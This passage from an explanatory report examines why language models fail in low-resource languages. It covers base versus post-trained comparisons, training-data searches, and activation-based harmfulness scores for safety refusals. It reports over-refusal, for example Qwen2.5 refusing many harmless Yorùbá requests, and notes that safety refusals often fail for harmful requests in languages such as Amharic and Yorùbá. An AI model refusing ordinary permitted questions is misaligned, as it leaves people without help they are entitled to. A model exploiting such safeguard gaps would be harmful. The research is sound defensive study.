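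| The same sentence or error code after different questions | A filter or a rule in the product | Compare the app with the API, using the same model version |
| An answer that stops partway | A length limit, a filter on answers or a lost connection | Ask for a two-sentence answer and check the stop code |
| Refusals of sensitive questions at similar rates in both languages, with few failures on neutral ones | A deliberate guardrail that covers both languages | Reword the questions and add harmless ones on the same subject |
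| Refusals of harmless questions in Zulu that get good answers in English | A misfiring guardrail | Use pairs of permitted and restricted questions that share most of their words |
| Refusals about one country's government but not another's | A country rule, learned caution or censored training text | Name several more countries, then change the language and the account's location |
| Different replies to the same question on different days | Randomness or a silent update | Repeat a fixed set of questions at least five times on each day |

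## Finding the cause inside an open model

Tests through a chat window can suggest that post-training made a model refuse, or that its training text lacked a fact, but they can't confirm either. Researchers can check more directly if they can download the model. *Apertus* distinguishes open-weight models, released only as finished parameters (the "weights"), from fully open ones, released with their training data, code and recipes as well. Qwen, Llama and Gemma are open-weight. OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, and the Swiss Apertus models are fully open. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) also releases checkpoints, copies of the model saved partway through training.

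A downloaded copy of an open model runs without the company's filters and standing instructions, so researchers can compare its answers with the online service's, much as a tester can compare a chat app with the API. If both refuse the same question, the cause is in the model, and the next step is to find out which training stage produced the refusal.

### Comparing a model before and after post-training

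Many developers release a *base model*, which has had only pretraining, alongside the post-trained version. If the base model can write sensibly in Zulu about storing medicine and the post-trained version refuses to, the refusal came from post-training. If the base model can't write usable Zulu at all, the problem started before post-training. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so researchers test them by giving them the opening of a text to continue, or by comparing the probabilities they assign to two sentences.

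*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* took the second approach, testing models in 101 languages on pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical ending. A model was right if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. In the seven languages with the most web text, the post-trained version of the largest Gemma 4 model got 8.0% of the pairs wrong that its base version had got right. In the 36 languages with the least text, the figure was 25.4%. The difference remained when the researchers compared pairs on which the base model had been equally confident.

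Post-training appears to damage a model's grasp of small languages, but some of the drop may come from how the researchers measured it. They scored the base model on plain sentences and the post-trained model on sentences inside its chat format, and Gemma 4's average accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76.1%. When they asked the models directly which sentence was correct, accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 82.3%.

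The loss also varied between model families. TinyAya, a small model designed for many languages, lost 1.4% of its above-chance accuracy, while Gemma 4 lost 30.9%. The developers hadn't published their training data or post-training recipes, so the study couldn't establish why the losses differed.

Comparing a model before and after post-training also works for political questions, although it can't show whether anyone intended the refusals that appear. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, used a different comparison that doesn't require knowing what behaviour to look for. They trained a second model to copy the tested model's internal processing on ordinary requests, then looked for requests that the two still processed differently. When they ranked requests by this difference in Qwen2.5, those related to political censorship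 ranked much higher than they would in a random order.

### Searching the training text

With a fully open model, researchers can check whether a language or fact was in the training text. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches an OLMo model's entire training data, including the post-training examples, for word-for-word matches with a reply, and returns them within seconds. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compares political stances in published training data with those of the models and reports a correlation of 0.88.

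To find out why the model failed the groundnut farmer near Kaolack, someone could search its training data for the leaf disease in Wolof, French and English. If no document in any language described the disease, the model had nothing to learn from. If only French documents did, the model would have to apply what it learned in French to a question in Wolof. If many Wolof documents did, the cause would have to be something else, such as post-training. These searches match exact strings, and Wolof spelling varies, so a search that finds nothing needs repeating with other spellings.

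In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) systematically traced what an early OLMo model wrote about different cultures back to its training text. They had the model complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures would probably eat or wear, 300 times per culture and topic. They then searched the training text for documents in which each food or garment appeared close to the culture's name, and checked whether the item was linked much more strongly to that culture than to others.

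For 65 of the 110 cultures, the model named no garment with such a link. It named clothes that anyone might wear, such as T-shirts, or clothes from better-documented cultures, such as kimonos for Koreans. Cultures that appeared in more documents tended to have more well-linked foods (a correlation of 0.67). The model is old, and current ones probably know more about clothing. But the researchers could check their explanation against the training text, whereas those who ranked countries with GPT-4o mini had to infer theirs from the rankings.

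A correlation doesn't prove that the text caused the answers. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it did by changing the text. They trained small models and asked them at intervals during training which of two countries was larger. Early on, the models tended to choose the country they had seen more often. France appears 211.5 million times in OLMo-2's training text and Brazil 67.3 million times, so a model that chose this way would choose France, although Brazil is about 15 times as large.

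When Chan and colleagues selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the habit became much weaker, though the selection also changed the text's subject matter, which may have contributed. The public checkpoints of OLMo-2 show a similar early phase. The versions with 13 billion and 32 billion parameters eventually learned to compare areas properly, but those with 1 billion and 7 billion never did. A small model can therefore give a wrong answer about a country simply because the country's name rarely appears in its training text.

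### Whether models recognise harmful requests

If a model answers a harmful request in Yorùbá, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases. With an open model, researchers can also examine its *activations*, the numbers each layer produces as it processes a request. The earlier study of single-word translation used activations to read a model's answers at intermediate layers. Activations can also contain a signal that a request is harmful.

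Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, looked for this signal in versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl. Ten languages had more than 1%, seven had between 0.1% and 1%, and six had less than 0.1% (Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yorùbá). In each language, the models received translations of the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests.

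On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the low-resource languages. They refused about 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource group. The table shows the percentages of harmful and harmless requests refused, in that order.

| Language | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5 / 0.4 | 97.9 / 2.0 | 92.7 / 0.4 |
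| Swahili | 22.9 / 9.0 | 86.2 / 1.0 | 38.6 / 0.8 |
| Amharic | 4.4 / 5.4 | 72.7 / 14.4 | 9.8 / 7.0 |
| Yorùbá | 43.5 / 39.8 | 66.6 / 30.4 | 20.8 / 9.8 |

Gemma refused harmful requests in Swahili nearly as often as in English, so protection isn't always weak in low-resource languages. Qwen refused harmless requests in Yorùbá almost as often as harmful ones, so its refusals there blocked many ordinary questions and gave little protection. Averaged over the three models, Yorùbá had by far the highest rate of over-refusal.

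GPT-4o-mini classified each reply as a refusal or not. Its labels matched human labels on 92.5% of a sample of 600, and most of its errors were answers labeled as refusals. Where refusal rates were very low, as in Qwen's Amharic, many of the replies not labeled as refusals may have been unusable rather than dangerous.

#### The harmfulness score

To measure the signal, Aziz and colleagues took the activation at the last token of each request, in one layer of the model. In Qwen this is a list of 3,584 numbers. They averaged these lists separately for harmful and harmless requests in the ten high-resource languages, then calculated:

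v = (average harmful − average harmless) / length of (average harmful − average harmless)

score = h · v

Here h is the activation for a new request, and v is the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one. The dot means multiplying each number in h by the matching number in v and adding up the results. This gives the *harmfulness score*, the projection of the activation onto that direction. A higher score means the request looks more like the harmful ones.

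The score still separated harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5. The numbers here are invented.

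| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7, 8 and 9 (average 8) | 1, 2 and 3 (average 2) |
| Yorùbá | 3, 4 and 5 (average 4) | −1, 0 and 1 (average 0) |

The model refuses all three harmful requests in English and none in Yorùbá. Yet a threshold of 2 on the Yorùbá scores would separate the harmful requests from the harmless ones without a mistake. If harmful and harmless requests in Yorùbá had both scored between 3 and 5, no threshold would have worked, and the model would have needed more training.

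Real models don't contain a single threshold like this. Still, when the researchers raised the harmfulness score, the models refused more often in many low-resource cases, though this generally took a larger increase than in high-resource languages. This supports the idea that low scores are part of the problem.

#### Recalibrating with 32 examples

The repair uses a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, and the model itself needs no further training. Aziz and colleagues trained the classifier on requests in the high-resource languages, plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language. They also used the target-language requests to set its threshold. When the classifier labels a request as harmful, the software raises the harmfulness score while the model generates its reply, which makes a refusal more likely.

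In the six low-resource languages, refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusal of harmless ones from 9.9% to 12.7%. Accuracy on a general-knowledge exam hardly changed. The 64 local examples mattered most for Llama. The repair widened the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from 26.6 points to 41.5 when it included those examples, but narrowed the gap to 19.0 when it didn't.

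That is a large improvement from a few dozen translated requests, but the models are still well short of the 87.9% they reached in high-resource languages. Qwen also refused more harmless requests in Yorùbá, with the rate rising from 39.8% to 48.6%.

The remaining failures had different causes in Gemma and Qwen. In 94% of Gemma's, the classifier had wrongly labelled a harmful request as harmless. In 68% of Qwen's, the classifier was right but the model still didn't refuse. This was especially common in Amharic. Perhaps Qwen writes Amharic too poorly to produce a recognisable refusal, in which case no change to the threshold would be enough.

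### Evidence that the signal is weak or missing

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They tested four African languages using harmful requests in two forms, a literal translation and a version that native speakers had adapted to local life. They also used the difference between average harmful and harmless activations, but measured how much of the English difference survived in each language:

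retained signal = 100 × (harmful average − harmless average in the language) / (harmful average − harmless average in English)

All four averages are scores along the English direction. The table gives the retained signal for literal translations, in per cent.

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
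| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |

A negative figure means the harmful requests scored lower on average than the harmless ones. Only Swahili in Llama kept more than 10% of the English signal. The local versions gave similar results, so unfamiliar cultural references are unlikely to be the main reason for the weaker signal.

Oppong and colleagues also estimated that the models had only about a 1% chance of producing a standard refusal phrase in response to harmful requests. That figure probably understates how often they refuse, because a refusal can be worded in many ways. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that poor tokenisation, especially in Amharic, may have distorted the activations. They also had no comparison language with a moderate amount of text and its own safety training.

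#### Models, languages or measures

Differences in models and languages can't explain the whole disagreement, because both studies tested Swahili and Amharic in Qwen2.5 and Llama. The studies' different measures explain more of it. In the invented example, the gap between the averages is 6 in English and 4 in Yorùbá, so 67% of the signal is retained. If the harmful Yorùbá requests instead scored 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the harmless ones 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the gap would be 0.4 and less than 7% of the signal would be retained, but a threshold of 0.8 would still separate the groups perfectly. A low retained signal therefore doesn't mean that the information is missing.

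The negative figures are harder to reconcile with the results from Aziz and colleagues, because a higher score should never point towards harmless requests. They may come from the direction, which one study took from English alone and the other from ten languages. The choice of layer could matter for Llama, where one study used layer 16 and the other layer 10, but hardly for Qwen, where they used layers 16 and 15. The measures also conflicted within the study that reported the negative figures. In Mistral, a classifier trained on English gave harmful Swahili requests fairly high probabilities of being unsafe, even though the retained signal was negative.

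The choice of harmless requests also has a large effect. The 23-language study used ordinary instructions, which are easy to distinguish from requests for help with a crime. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) repeated this kind of test in Qwen2.5, then switched to a set in which harmless requests closely resembled harmful ones. The table gives the percentage of random pairs in which the harmful request scored higher.

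| Language | Ordinary harmless requests | Look-alike harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| French | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Swahili | 99.1 | 78.6 |
| Amharic | 97.7 | 56.1 |

A second model, Aya Expanse, gave similar results. So the signal seems strong enough to flag a blatantly harmful request in Swahili but much less reliable for finer distinctions. In Amharic, it was nearly useless for the look-alikes.

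Poor translation might account for some of the drop. A question about killing a frozen computer program is harmless in English, but a clumsy translation could turn it into a question about killing something alive. Balani and Panda checked the translations by translating the requests back into English. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored almost the same, yet separation fell by 21 points in Telugu and only 4 and 2 in the other two. Poor translation therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect, although translating back can hide a mistake by restoring the original English word. Languages whose words were split into more tokens also tended to have larger drops, but nine languages were too few to separate this from the shortage of training text.

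Some models may also detect harm and write refusals in largely separate steps. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that a multilingual model detected harm in its middle layers, similarly across several Indian languages, and produced the refusal in later layers. The activation changes for the two steps were nearly unrelated, so a model could detect harm about equally well in two languages and still refuse much more often in one. This supports the more optimistic account, but the study included no African languages.

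Both accounts are probably right about different requests. Recalibration looks promising for obvious crimes, where the signal is usually present, but it may help less with the farmer's question about leftover pesticide, which is harmless but resembles a dangerous one. The repaired models' 12.7% refusal rate was measured on ordinary instructions, so it is a poor guide to how often they would refuse questions like the farmer's. A better test would pair harmless and harmful questions on the same subject, written by native speakers.

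### What remains hidden in closed models

Researchers can't download the models behind the leading commercial chatbots, search their training text or read their activations. They can still narrow down the cause of a failure by testing the models from outside. For example, the Nigerian statistics test by Afolabi and colleagues suggested that most of the facts were missing from the models, not just lost in translation. But such a test can't show whether the developers never collected the survey report that held most of the answers, filtered it out, or included it too few times for the models to learn it.

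The same limit applies to refusals. If a closed model answers a harmful request in Hausa, nobody outside the company can check whether its activations contained a harmfulness signal. Results from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are weak evidence about closed models, because the largest commercial models handle low-resource languages much better and often also have filters.

Companies could disclose a lot without releasing their models. They could report how much text they had in each language before and after filtering, which would show whether text in a language was scarce on the web or removed by filtering. They could also report the number of post-training examples in each language and how many were translations, which would show whether a model had been trained on any refusals in Hausa. Test scores for each language before and after post-training would show any damage done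 at that stage.

A tool for searching the training data would help with individual facts. *OLMoTrace* notes that its method works for any model whose provider has the full training data, so a company could let approved researchers run searches without giving them the text itself. Tests that read activations are riskier to open to outsiders, because the same access could help someone weaken a model's safeguards. The company or an independent auditor could run these tests privately and publish only the results for each language.
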